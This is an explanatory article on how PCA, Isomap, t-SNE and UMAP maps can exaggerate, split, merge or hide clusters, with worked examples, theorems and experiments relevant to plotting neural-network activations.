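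The Isomap code in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, links each point to its five nearest neighbours by default and warns if the graph is in pieces (*_isomap.py*). It then calls a function in *graph.py* that joins each pair of pieces with one link between their closest points, a method the developers call "hacky". Suppose the activation vectors form two parallel rows, each 10 units long and 1 unit apart, and the joining link falls at one end. Two points facing each other at the other end are 1 unit apart in activation space, but the path between them is 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 units long. Isomap would draw the two rows end to end, as one line with a small gap in the middle. With three or more clusters, *Isometric Multi-Manifolds Learning* notes, the new links can even change distances inside a cluster, because a path between two of its points may now pass through another cluster.

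For a data set of mouse brain cells, Coda and colleagues used a different substitute, setting every distance between unconnected parts to the largest distance within any one part. If each cluster is a separate part, this makes all clusters equally far apart, whatever their real arrangement. Equal spacing is the arrangement that classical scaling preserves least well on two axes.

### What a PCA map keeps

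PCA chooses the flat projection that keeps the total of squared distances between points as large as possible. Long distances dominate that total, so PCA tends to preserve the large-scale arrangement. On the three shapes, the ranking of distances in Coda and colleagues' PCA map correlated with the original ranking at 0.98, compared with 0.84 for t-SNE. But those data had only three dimensions, so PCA had to drop just one.

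Outliers stay visible on the map for the same reason, sometimes leaving the clusters less separated. For example, 1,000 points might form ten equidistant clusters, again 6 standard deviations apart. Moving one point 100 standard deviations away in a new direction creates a variance of about 11 in that direction, compared with 2.8 in each direction that separates the clusters. The map's first axis then shows the outlier, which leaves only the second to separate the clusters, and the root-mean-square distance between their centres falls from 2.8 to 2 standard deviations.

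A gap in a PCA map is much better evidence than an overlap. Projection splits the squared distance between two points into a part that the map shows and a part that it drops:

$$\|x-y\|^2 = (\text{distance on the map})^2 + (\text{distance dropped})^2.$$

The dropped part can't be negative, so PCA never places points farther apart on the map than they are in activation space. Two groups at least 5 units apart on a PCA map are also at least 5 units apart in activation space. PCA therefore could not have produced the false gap between short and long statements in the earlier example. Isomap can place points farther apart on the map than they are in activation space, as it does with the two parallel rows.

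The guarantee assumes that both axes keep their original scale. Some software divides each component by its standard deviation, which can stretch a narrow gap into a wide one. A gap between a few points may also fill in as more data are added.

The gap between two separate clusters may be small compared with the combined distance across all the other directions. Suppose two clusters in a 512-neuron layer have centres 6 apart and a standard deviation of 1 along every axis. Two points from the same cluster are typically about 32 apart, and two from different clusters about 32.6, which gives a silhouette score of only about 0.02. Yet the clusters hardly overlap along the line through their centres, so a linear classifier could tell them apart almost without error.

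Clusters that overlap on the map may still be far apart in the original space, because the projection can drop any amount of the distance between them. Choosing a better plane or using a curved map would not remove the problem. Li and Mossel prove this for points scattered evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Any two-dimensional map of these points places nearly every point very close to another that was a substantial distance away on the sphere. Relative to the size of the map, the distance between the two on the map shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of points.

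## How t-SNE and UMAP make room between clusters

Unlike PCA and Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP do little to preserve long distances. They record which points are neighbours in activation space, give every point a starting position on the plane, and move the points until neighbours lie close together. Points that are not neighbours must be kept apart, but how far apart matters little. Both methods can therefore separate clusters that would overlap under PCA, but the width of the gap between two clusters is poor evidence of their distance in activation space.

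### Distances become similarities

t-SNE first turns distances into similarities. Van der Maaten and Hinton define the similarity of point j to point i as the probability of drawing j in a lottery among i's possible neighbours, with better odds for closer points:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k \ne i} g_{ik}}, \qquad g_{ij} = e^{-r_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here r_ij is the distance between points i and j in activation space, and g is a Gaussian curve, which falls quickly once the distance exceeds the width σ_i. The denominator makes the probabilities for each point add up to 1.

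Every point has its own σ_i. The user chooses a *perplexity*, and the software searches for the σ_i that gives each point's probabilities that value:

$$\text{perplexity}_i = 2^{h_i}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{j|i}\,\log_2\frac{1}{p_{j|i}}$$

This value is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. For example, if 30 neighbours each have a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Typical values run from 5 to 50.

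The search for σ_i removes differences in scale. Suppose two clusters are far apart, and one is a copy of the other enlarged ten times. Then σ_i is ten times as large in the wider cluster, and the similarities inside the two clusters are identical, so t-SNE has no information about which is wider.

Finally, t-SNE averages the two directions:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

t-SNE computes the similarity of two points by adding the probability of each given the other and dividing by 2n, where n is the number of points. This gives outliers a definite place on the map. An outlier has almost no probability given any other point, but the probabilities of the other points given the outlier add up to 1, so its similarities total at least 1/(2n).

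### The map and its objective

On the map, t-SNE computes similarities from a different curve. If d_ij is the distance between two points on the map, then

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \ne l} w_{kl}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+d_{ij}^2}.$$

The curve w is a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, also known as a Cauchy distribution. It has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances. t-SNE looks for the positions that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

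$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

C rises much more when the map separates close neighbours than when it puts two distant points side by side. A pair of close neighbours with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001 adds 0.46 to C. With the two values reversed, the pair's own term is only −0.005, and C rises indirectly, because the similarity given to that pair leaves less for other pairs.

SNE compared one-directional probabilities and used a Gaussian on the map as well as in the original space. t-SNE averages the two directions, which mainly simplifies the calculation. It also replaces the map's Gaussian with a heavy-tailed curve, which makes room between clusters.

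### How the heavy tail stretches gaps

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Ignore the sums that normalise the similarities, and measure distances in activation space in units of σ_i. A pair at distance r then has similarity exp(−r²/2). t-SNE matches this on the map at the distance d where

$$e^{-r^2/2} = \frac{1}{1+d^2}, \qquad d = \sqrt{e^{r^2/2}-1}.$$

SNE's curve on the map is exp(−d²), which gives d = r/√2 and keeps all distances in proportion.

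| Distance in activation space | Similarity | Matching map distance, SNE | Matching map distance, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 2.8 | 54.6 |

t-SNE's curve shrinks distances below about 1.6 and stretches longer ones by a rapidly increasing factor. If neighbours within a cluster are 1 apart and the next cluster is 3 away, the matching map distance to that cluster is nearly 12 times the one between neighbours. Moving the cluster from 3 to 4 makes its matching map distance almost six times as long. The formula can't be used to convert a gap on a real map back into a distance, because no layout could give every pair its matching distance and normalisation changes the numbers.

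For clusters that are farther apart, the distance between them may have no effect on the map. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) explain that modern t-SNE software keeps similarities only for each point's nearest neighbours, and that the number of neighbours is three times the perplexity. At the usual default perplexity of 30, that is 90 neighbours. If the 90 nearest neighbours of every point lie in its own cluster, all similarities between clusters are exactly zero. Moving one cluster ten times as far away would then leave the similarities unchanged, and t-SNE would draw the same map from the same starting positions.

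Even the distances to close neighbours matter less than one might expect from the formulas. Böhm and colleagues replaced the Gaussian similarities with equally strong links between each point and its 15 nearest neighbours, and the map of MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, hardly changed.

### Attraction and repulsion

t-SNE finds the positions by gradient descent, which moves every point a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The step for point i is proportional to

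$$\sum_j p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_j - y_i) \;+\; \sum_j q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i - y_j),$$

where y_i is its position on the map. The first sum pulls the point towards its neighbours, and the second pushes it away from every other point. Only the pull contains the similarities from activation space. The push depends on nothing but the current layout, so the force that opens gaps between clusters takes no account of how far apart the clusters really are.

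In SNE, the force between two points grows in proportion to their distance on the map, which is why many weak pulls could crush the clusters together. In t-SNE, the factor w makes the pull weaken as the distance grows beyond 1, so a few weak links between two clusters can't merge them.

Two clusters with no links between them have no ideal distance on the map. Moving them farther apart doesn't change the pull between any linked points, and it always lowers the objective a little. The push between two distant points falls with the cube of their distance, so the clusters slow down until they barely move and the map looks settled. The final width of the gap depends partly on when the software stops.

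The points usually start in a tiny random cloud. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the p_ij by 4 for the first 50 steps, which they called *early exaggeration*. Later software commonly uses a factor of 12 for 250 steps. The stronger pull gathers neighbours into tight clumps that can move past one another easily.

### What UMAP does differently

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but they also describe it as a way of drawing a weighted graph:

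1. Link each point to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. A link of length d gets the weight exp(−max(0, d − ρ_i)/σ_i), where ρ_i is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour. The software chooses σ_i so that the weights for each point add up to log₂ k.
2. If the two directions of a link have weights u and v, combine them into u + v − uv.
3. Lay out the points so that their similarities w on the map match the combined weights v_ij.

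Because of ρ_i, the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, so an isolated activation vector is connected to its nearest neighbour as strongly as a vector in the middle of a dense cluster is.

UMAP's map curve resembles t-SNE's, but the user can change it with a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points may pack together. This setting affects how compact the clusters look, although McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

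UMAP's stated objective is a cross-entropy. Apart from a part that the data fix in advance, it adds up the following quantity over all pairs:

$$-v_{ij}\log w_{ij} - (1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})$$

The second term grows when two points that are not neighbours come close on the map, so in theory UMAP penalises false merges directly. Computing this term for all pairs would be slow, so each time the software pulls a point towards a neighbour, it pushes the point away from a few others chosen at random, usually five.

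Böhm and colleagues found that this sampling greatly weakens the repulsion. They wrote a version of UMAP that computes every push, and had to multiply the repulsion by about 0.0001 to reproduce an ordinary UMAP map of the MNIST digits. At full strength, repulsion dominated the map. They concluded that UMAP's compact clusters come from the sampling rather than from the cross-entropy or the topology, which popular explanations credit. The effective repulsion is also inversely proportional to the number of points in the sample.

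### One dial between the two methods

Both t-SNE and UMAP balance a pull against a push, so Böhm and colleagues tested whether changing that balance in t-SNE would produce maps like UMAP's. They left the exaggeration on for the whole run and varied its strength. On MNIST, they also measured recall of each point's 15 nearest neighbours.

| Pull multiplied by | Map of the ten digits | Neighbour recall |
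|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard t-SNE) | Ten clusters with little white space between them | 34% |
| 4 (similar to UMAP) | Smaller clusters with much more white space; 4, 7 and 9 form one group, and 3, 5 and 8 another | 12% |
| 30 | Clusters joined to one another | 6% |

The digits 4, 7 and 9 overlapped completely at still higher values, while the clusters swelled and merged at values below 1. A factor of 4 gave maps close to UMAP's on all the data sets tested, with similar neighbour recall. Between factors 1 and 4, the white space on the digit map grew while recall fell by almost two thirds, so wide gaps don't indicate that a map is accurate.

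*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) explains why sampling has this effect. t-SNE divides the map similarities by their sum, which is typically between 50 and 100 times the number of points. Sampling in effect replaces this sum with a fixed constant, the number of pairs divided by the number of random pushes per pull. For 70,000 points and five pushes per pull, the constant is about 7,000 times the number of points. Linked points have to move much closer together to match it. By varying only this constant, Damrich and colleagues produced close copies of both t-SNE and UMAP maps. Very small values made the digit clusters overlap, larger ones made them compact and separate, and the largest made them merge.

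The better setting depends on the question. Böhm and colleagues also simulated a chain of 20 Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions, each 6 standard deviations from the one before. Without early exaggeration and from a random start, standard t-SNE showed 20 clear clusters but lost their order along the chain. When they multiplied the pull by 30, the chain reappeared and the individual clusters almost vanished. A researcher who wants to know whether a layer's activations form steps or a continuous progression could therefore get either answer from the same data, depending on the setting.

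### Early exaggeration as spectral clustering

Cai and Ma (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, explain how clusters form in the first place. While the cloud of points is still tiny, every w_ij is close to 1, and each step of early exaggeration multiplies the coordinates by nearly the same matrix:

$$y^{(t+1)} \approx \left[I - hL(\alpha P - H_n)\right]y^{(t)}$$

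Here α is the exaggeration factor, h is the step size, P is the matrix of similarities p_ij, and H_n is a small uniform repulsion between all pairs. L is the graph Laplacian, which equals D − A for a matrix of link strengths A, where D is the diagonal matrix of each point's total link strength.

Repeatedly multiplying by a matrix is a standard way to find its leading eigenvectors. Here, those are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. Spectral clustering uses the same eigenvectors to divide a graph into groups. If the similarity graph consists of separate pieces, these eigenvectors are constant on each piece, so all the points in a piece move towards the average of their starting positions.

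Suppose a cluster has only two points, which start at 0.010 and −0.002 along one axis. At every step, each point moves 40% of the way towards the other. After one step they are at 0.0052 and 0.0028, and after two at 0.0042 and 0.0038. They converge on 0.004, the average of their starting positions.

The links determine which points gather together, but the starting positions determine where they gather. If those positions are random, so is the arrangement of the clusters at the end of this stage. Cai and Ma mapped 1,600 images of the digits 2, 4, 6 and 8 from several random starts, and two clusters that were neighbours on one map were not neighbours on another. Starting from a PCA map, as Böhm and colleagues usually did, removes this randomness.

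When the exaggeration ends, the clusters begin to repel one another. Cai and Ma prove that, while the map is still small, each cluster pushes outside points away from its centre with a force proportional to the number of points it contains. The whole map expands quickly and then makes finer adjustments.

If a few links join the clusters, early exaggeration has to stop in time, or it will draw all the points together. Cai and Ma found that the digit clusters formed properly when this stage lasted 54 steps, but when it lasted 253, close to the common default of 250, they had disappeared by the end of the stage and the final map showed false clusters. Their safe number of steps may not carry over to most real software, which uses momentum to speed up the process, because they analysed a version without it.

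According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the connection describes how the optimisation behaves locally and does not make t-SNE a spectral method.

### When clusters provably come out separated

The first proof about clusters in t-SNE's early exaggeration came from Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*. For n points divided into clusters, they assume the following:

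- Any two points i and j in the same cluster of size m have similarity p_ij ≥ 1/(10nm).
- For each point i, αh times the sum of its similarities to its own cluster lies between 1/100 and 9/10.
- All points start within the square [−0.01, 0.01]².

Each cluster on the map then shrinks exponentially until its diameter is at most

$$c\,h\left(\alpha\sum_{j\,\text{in other clusters}} p_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

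where c is a constant. The bound is useful only if the points have very little similarity to other clusters.

The first condition requires every pair of points in a cluster to have at least roughly a tenth of an even share of the similarity, although Linderman and Steinerberger note that it would be enough for slightly more than half of each point's pairs to meet this threshold. Software that keeps 90 neighbours per point gives most pairs in a 500-point cluster a similarity of zero, so even the weaker condition fails.

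This theorem shows that clusters shrink, but two of them could still shrink to the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered that extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that it almost never happens under stronger conditions. They require k clusters, each with at least 0.1n/k points, and a number γ > 0 such that:

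- *The clusters are roughly spherical.* Each cluster has a value b such that all squared distances between its points are at least b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- *The clusters are well separated.* The squared distance between any two points in different clusters is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of the two clusters' values of b.

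The theorem also fixes the settings. The number of clusters must be far smaller than n^(1/5), σ_i² must be γ/4 times the squared distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, the step size h must be 1, and α must satisfy

$$k^2\sqrt{n}\,\log n \ll \alpha \ll n.$$

After a number of steps proportional to (n log n)/α, with probability at least 0.99 over the random start, any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point in another cluster.

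Suppose the smallest squared distance in each cluster is 20% below b, so that γ = 0.25. With 2,000 points, squared distances between clusters must then be at least 2.9 times b, so the distances themselves must be at least about 1.7 times √b. Nearly identical inputs require much greater separation, because one very short distance inside a cluster increases γ. With ten clusters and fewer than about two million points, no α meets the theorem's conditions, even if "far smaller" means only "smaller". The theorem explains why t-SNE can separate clusters, but it does not guarantee separation in an ordinary plot with 2,000 points and an exaggeration factor of 12.

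t-SNE provably separates round Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in d dimensions when their centres are only about d^(1/4) apart, up to logarithmic factors. In a 512-neuron layer, two points in the same cluster are typically 32 apart, and their squared distance varies by about 64. Centres Δ apart add Δ² to the squared distances between clusters, which exceeds that variation once Δ is above 8. The logarithmic factors raise the required separation far above 8 for a layer this size, but the proof shows that in high dimensions t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are much closer together than typical points within a cluster. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with ten Gaussian clusters whose centres are half a cluster radius apart, which t-SNE separated but PCA merged.

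They also prove a partial result for two Gaussian clusters with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. t-SNE still gathers nearly all of the narrower cluster into a visible group.

In practice, t-SNE often works even when the conditions in the proofs aren't met. Cai and Ma's theorem for Gaussian clusters requires centres about √d standard deviations apart in d dimensions. In their test with 1,500 points from six clusters in 100 dimensions, t-SNE still showed the clusters when they reduced the smallest distance between centres from 10 standard deviations to 6.3.

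These theorems all assume clustered data and predict the map, but someone looking at a plot has to infer the structure of the data from the map. Linderman and Steinerberger infer that if t-SNE shows k clusters at a large α and a small step size, the data contain exactly k clusters. But this inference assumes that the data are clustered, and researchers often draw the map to find out whether they are.

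## When t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate, split or hide clusters

Clear islands in a t-SNE map don't show how distinct the clusters are in activation space. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with strong clusters and data with very weak ones can produce exactly the same map. If a data set has at least two points in each cluster and an average silhouette score of, say, 0.6, then for any smaller positive score, such as 0.06 or 0.0006, there is another data set with that score and the same number of points, division into clusters and possible final t-SNE maps. (A possible final map is a layout in which the pull and the push on every point balance.) The theorem holds at every perplexity, so trying several perplexities will not show which data set produced the map.

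In an extreme case, a map shrinks two equal clusters to a single dot each, for a perfect silhouette score of 1. Bergam and colleagues showed that this is the best possible map for a series of data sets whose own silhouette scores range from 1 down to almost 0.

### A constant that cancels

The cause is in t-SNE's first step, which turns distances into similarities. Suppose we add the same constant C to every squared distance. The similarity of point j to point i becomes

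$$\frac{e^{-(r_{ij}^2+C)/(2\sigma_i^2)}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-(r_{ik}^2+C)/(2\sigma_i^2)}} = \frac{e^{-C/(2\sigma_i^2)}\,e^{-r_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}}{e^{-C/(2\sigma_i^2)}\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-r_{ik}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}} = p_{j|i}.$$

The factor that contains C appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities are therefore the same as before for every σ_i, and the search for σ_i finds the same value. Later steps don't use the original distances, so the constant has no effect on the objective.

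For example, if points are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 3 apart between them, every point has a silhouette score of (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the squared distances from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109.

| | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score | Similarity to a point in the other cluster, relative to one in the same cluster (σ = 1) |
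|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.018 |
| 100 added to every squared distance | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 | 0.018 |

Points with these new distances exist. If we give each point its own new axis and move it √50 ≈ 7.07 along that axis, any two points differ by 7.07 on two of the new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

### What the impostor keeps

Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a well-known set of gene measurements from 2,638 blood cells. They scaled down the squared distances between cells so that the largest equalled a small number ε, added 1 to each, and used classical scaling to find points with the resulting distances. With ε = 0.01, no distance is more than 0.5% longer than any other. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor were hard to tell apart, although the impostor had a much lower silhouette score.

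Adding a constant does not change the order of the distances, so every point in the impostor has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the real data. The impostor's map therefore shows which cells group together as well as the original map does, but it is misleading about how much closer the members of a group are to one another than to everything else.

The impostor's clusters are still as easy to separate as the originals, despite their low silhouette score. In the worked example, the points have not moved along their original axes, so a flat boundary that separated the clusters before still separates them. The theorem therefore proves that t-SNE can exaggerate a gap relative to the width of the clusters, which is a false separation if a reader takes the width of the gap literally. However, the example does not show t-SNE creating a division where none existed.

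An exact impostor also needs many dimensions. The one for the blood cells has 2,637, compared with 50 in the original data, because each point needs its own direction. A layer with 512 neurons has too few dimensions for an exact impostor of 2,000 activation vectors. But ordinary noise has nearly the same effect in far fewer dimensions.

### The same property filters noise

Lee and Verleysen (2011) had described the cancelling constant years earlier, in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, and regarded it as the main reason SNE and t-SNE work so well. In many dimensions, distances between random points concentrate, meaning they are all large and nearly equal. For Gaussian noise in M dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distances is only √(2/M) times their mean. Distances in a plane don't concentrate like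 this, so a method that tries to copy the distances directly is bound to fail. t-SNE avoids the problem because the part that all squared distances share cancels out.

In the earlier example of two clusters in a 512-neuron layer, noise adds about 1,000 to every squared distance, give or take 64. t-SNE cancels the 1,000, so only the variation of 64 affects its map. The silhouette score does not cancel it, and was close to 0. Bergam and colleagues concede that this cancellation may be useful. They drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500 and up to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances became more alike, but the t-SNE map hardly changed.

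Lee and Verleysen tested the explanation by including each point's zero distance to itself in the similarities, which stops the constant from cancelling. With this change, t-SNE kept fewer neighbours on both 1,000 points of Gaussian noise and 1,000 handwritten digits. They also found that standard t-SNE did poorly when half of the digit images were noisy copies of the other half. The very short distances between copies made it keep few neighbours beyond the copy itself. Activation vectors from nearly identical prompts could cause the same problem.

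Whether the cancelled constant is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. Hiding hundreds of irrelevant axes may help a researcher who is asking whether a layer distinguishes French from German inputs at all, but it will mislead one who is asking whether language accounts for a large part of the variation in the layer.

### Any map from almost equal distances

Shrinking a data set enough before adding the constant makes its distances almost equal. Bergam and colleagues deduce that data sets with nearly equal distances can produce every map that t-SNE can produce. Any two of these maps, however different, can come from data sets whose squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by less than any smaller margin. They demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points, where changing the squared distances by at most 1% gave strikingly different maps.

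This result is relevant to plots of activations because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal. However, the small changes in distance are coordinated. To make two islands of 100 points each, all 10,000 squared distances between the groups must be slightly larger than those within them, which random variation will almost never produce. A consistent 1% difference across 10,000 pairs is real structure, though faint. The result shows that a striking map may reflect very little of the total variation, but it does not show that t-SNE draws arbitrary pictures of noise.

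Researchers often use PCA to reduce their data to a few dozen dimensions before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact cancellation, because PCA drops most of the axes that carry the constant, but it doesn't remove the problem. With 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

Their results for UMAP are weaker and purely experimental. UMAP drew the blood cells and their impostor with much the same clusters but in different positions, and it was just as unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. The match is probably inexact because the weight of a UMAP link depends on d − ρ_i, the distance to a neighbour minus the distance to the nearest neighbour. A constant cancels here if it is added to the distances themselves, rather than to their squares, so UMAP also has exact impostors,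 but different ones. In the first example of true and false statements, adding 10 to every distance lowered the silhouette score from 0.62 to 0.22, but it would leave all of UMAP's link weights unchanged.

### Gaps that crowding cannot explain

The lack of room in a plane may not explain all of these distortions. A good test is to run t-SNE on data that already lie in a plane, since a perfect map then exists and t-SNE only has to reproduce it.

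Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters in a plane. t-SNE separated the clusters and moved the points from the overlap to the edges of the two separated clusters. To find out how, Liu and colleagues added one new point to the data and moved it in small steps along the straight line between the two centres. At each step they calculated where t-SNE would place it, keeping the rest of the map fixed. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. They call this kind of jump "overconfidence-inducing" because the map makes points of mixed membership look as if they clearly belong to one cluster.

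The heavy tail of t-SNE's map curve can produce such a jump. Suppose a point has two equally close neighbours, one on each of two islands that are 10 units apart on the map. If we ignore the push, t-SNE's cost for the two links is log(1 + y²) + log(1 + (10 − y)²), where y is the point's distance from the first island. The cost is 6.5 halfway between the islands but only 4.6 next to either one, so the point settles near one neighbour and far from the other. With the Gaussian curve of SNE, the cost is y² + (10 − y)², which is 50 halfway and 100 at either island, so the point would settle in the middle. In this simple model, the middle stops being the lowest-cost position for t-SNE as soon as the islands are more than 2 units apart.

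Lack of room pushes clusters together on any flat map, as in the PCA plot of ten equidistant clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the heavy tail to relieve this crowding, but it pulls clusters apart even when they already had enough room. The cancelling constant is separate from both effects, because SNE already had it before t-SNE added the heavy tail.

A method can also keep neighbours without widening the gaps. Lee and Verleysen doubt that crowding explains t-SNE's success, because NeRV, a relative of SNE without a heavy tail, performed as well as t-SNE in tests by NeRV's developers. In *Can MDS rival with t-SNE by using the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025), Lee, Lambert and colleagues measured how much two points' neighbourhoods differ and used the result as a distance in older mapping methods. One version scored higher than t-SNE on five of eight data sets in a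 test of neighbour recall across all neighbourhood sizes, and the new maps lacked t-SNE's magnified gaps.

The width of a gap also depends on the perplexity and the number of points. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the map showed this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, no perplexity they tried showed the arrangement well. A likely reason is that, at perplexity 50, t-SNE has to count points from other clusters as neighbors when each cluster has 50 points, but not when each has 200.

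### Clumps in pure noise

t-SNE can also divide data that have no clusters at all. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2, the map showed what looked like dramatic clusters. Anyone adjusting the perplexity until some structure appeared would probably have stopped there.

Two points in this cloud are typically about 14 apart, and even the nearest of the other 499 is roughly 11 or 12 away. Despite this small difference, t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 gives each point a high similarity to a couple of others and almost none to the rest. The points therefore gather into small groups with little attraction between them, and repulsion opens gaps between the groups.

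At perplexity 30, the same points formed a disc of almost uniform density, with no clusters. A Gaussian cloud on a plane would be densest in the middle, but in 100 dimensions nearly all the points lie at about the same distance from the centre, with roughly equal spaces between them. Wattenberg and colleagues consider the map more accurate in this respect than any linear projection could be.

Few researchers would choose a perplexity of 2, but Liu and colleagues saw the same fragmentation in their two flat clusters at perplexity 5, the bottom of the usual range of 5 to 50. When they moved the added point steadily between the centres, it crossed the map in irregular jumps because the loss had many local minima where a point could get stuck. A higher perplexity removed most of these minima. Unlike the overconfident gaps, which opened where two real clusters met, the false clumps appeared at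 arbitrary places.

Repeating a t-SNE run can expose some false splits. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped points along a trefoil knot, a single closed loop in three dimensions, five times at perplexity 2. Two runs gave an unbroken circle, and three broke the loop in different ways. At perplexity 50, all five runs looked the same. But false splits can also occur at high perplexity. Liu and colleagues found that t-SNE cut a Swiss roll of 1,000 points into two pieces at perplexity 150. Very high values can also merge real clusters.

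### One added point

t-SNE can also merge clusters that are separate in the original data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clearly separate groups. When they added a single point at the mean of the data and ran t-SNE again, the map no longer showed the two groups.

In so many dimensions, every point is closer to the mean than to any other point. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, two points in the same cluster are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the cluster's centre. If the two centres are close together, each point is only slightly farther than that from the mean of the data. The point added at the mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of all 400 others, making it the most extreme kind of hub.

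The hub pulls every point towards the same spot and also makes t-SNE count more distant points as near. Suppose the centres of the two clusters are 10 standard deviations apart and the perplexity is 30. By a rough calculation, the hub takes about half of each point's similarity. To reach a perplexity of 30 with the other half, t-SNE needs a much larger σ_i, which spreads that half over almost all the remaining points. This raises the similarity of a typical point in the other cluster from about 15% to more than 70% of that of a typical point in the same cluster, so the difference between the clusters nearly disappears.

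Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can hide clusters completely at perplexity 1, where it uses only each point's nearest neighbour. They compare a set of equidistant points, which has a silhouette score of 0 however one divides it, with a set that has two clusters and a score of 0.42. Adding a point at the mean of each set makes that point the nearest neighbour of all the others. t-SNE then computes the same similarities for both sets, so no map could show which one had the clusters.

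Adding the hub barely changed the PCA map, because a point at the mean adds nothing to the variance in any direction. Crowding is part of the problem, since no flat map has room for so extreme a hub. But PCA keeps the clusters separate because it ignores the hub's links, so the false merge in t-SNE comes from the links it is designed to preserve.

This is a constructed worst case, and ordinary points have much less influence. In tests on simulated and real data, Liu and colleagues deleted one point and reran t-SNE. The map shifted by an average of 4% to 7% of its overall size with 1,000 points and 3% to 4% with 5,000. Bergam and colleagues also point out that hubs this extreme can occur only when the data points are nearly equidistant. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

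The worst case is still relevant to activations. In t-SNE, adding one hub was still enough to destroy the clusters in simulated data with 5,000 points, and adding a larger number of points blurred the topics in sentence embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. A researcher could accidentally create a hub by including a layer's mean activation vector in the plot as a reference point.

### Outliers drawn into the crowd

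t-SNE moves outliers closer to the other points. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the widest empty strip between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that this ratio is at most about 3.3 in any final t-SNE map of a large data set, even if it was a million in the original space. In their experiments, the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

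t-SNE limits how far an outlier can be from the other points on the map because it sets each point's total similarity to at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of points. If the outlier were too far away, the pull toward the other points from those similarities would exceed the push away from them, so the layout could not be final.

In a sample of 5,050 credit card records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the normal records, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside the clusters than t-SNE did. This makes t-SNE and UMAP plots poor tools for finding the few inputs that a network responds to unusually. A group of such inputs that is far from the others may look like the edge of an ordinary cluster.

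### Clusters that t-SNE leaves shapeless

No one has to tamper with the data for t-SNE to miss clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present five real or simulated data sets, with between 58,000 and 11 million points, in which t-SNE showed no major clusters:

- Shuttle, sensor readings from a spacecraft, and IJCNN, readings from ten engines
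- TomoRadar, radar profiles of forests
- a set of measurements of single cells
- Higgs, simulated particle collisions

For each data set, they sorted the table of t-SNE's input similarities by cluster. High similarities fell mostly in blocks along the diagonal, so they were mostly between points in the same cluster. They then ran t-SNE for ten times the default number of steps. The first three maps each looked like a single diamond filled with many small groups, the cell data became almost a ball, and the collisions became a "hairball".

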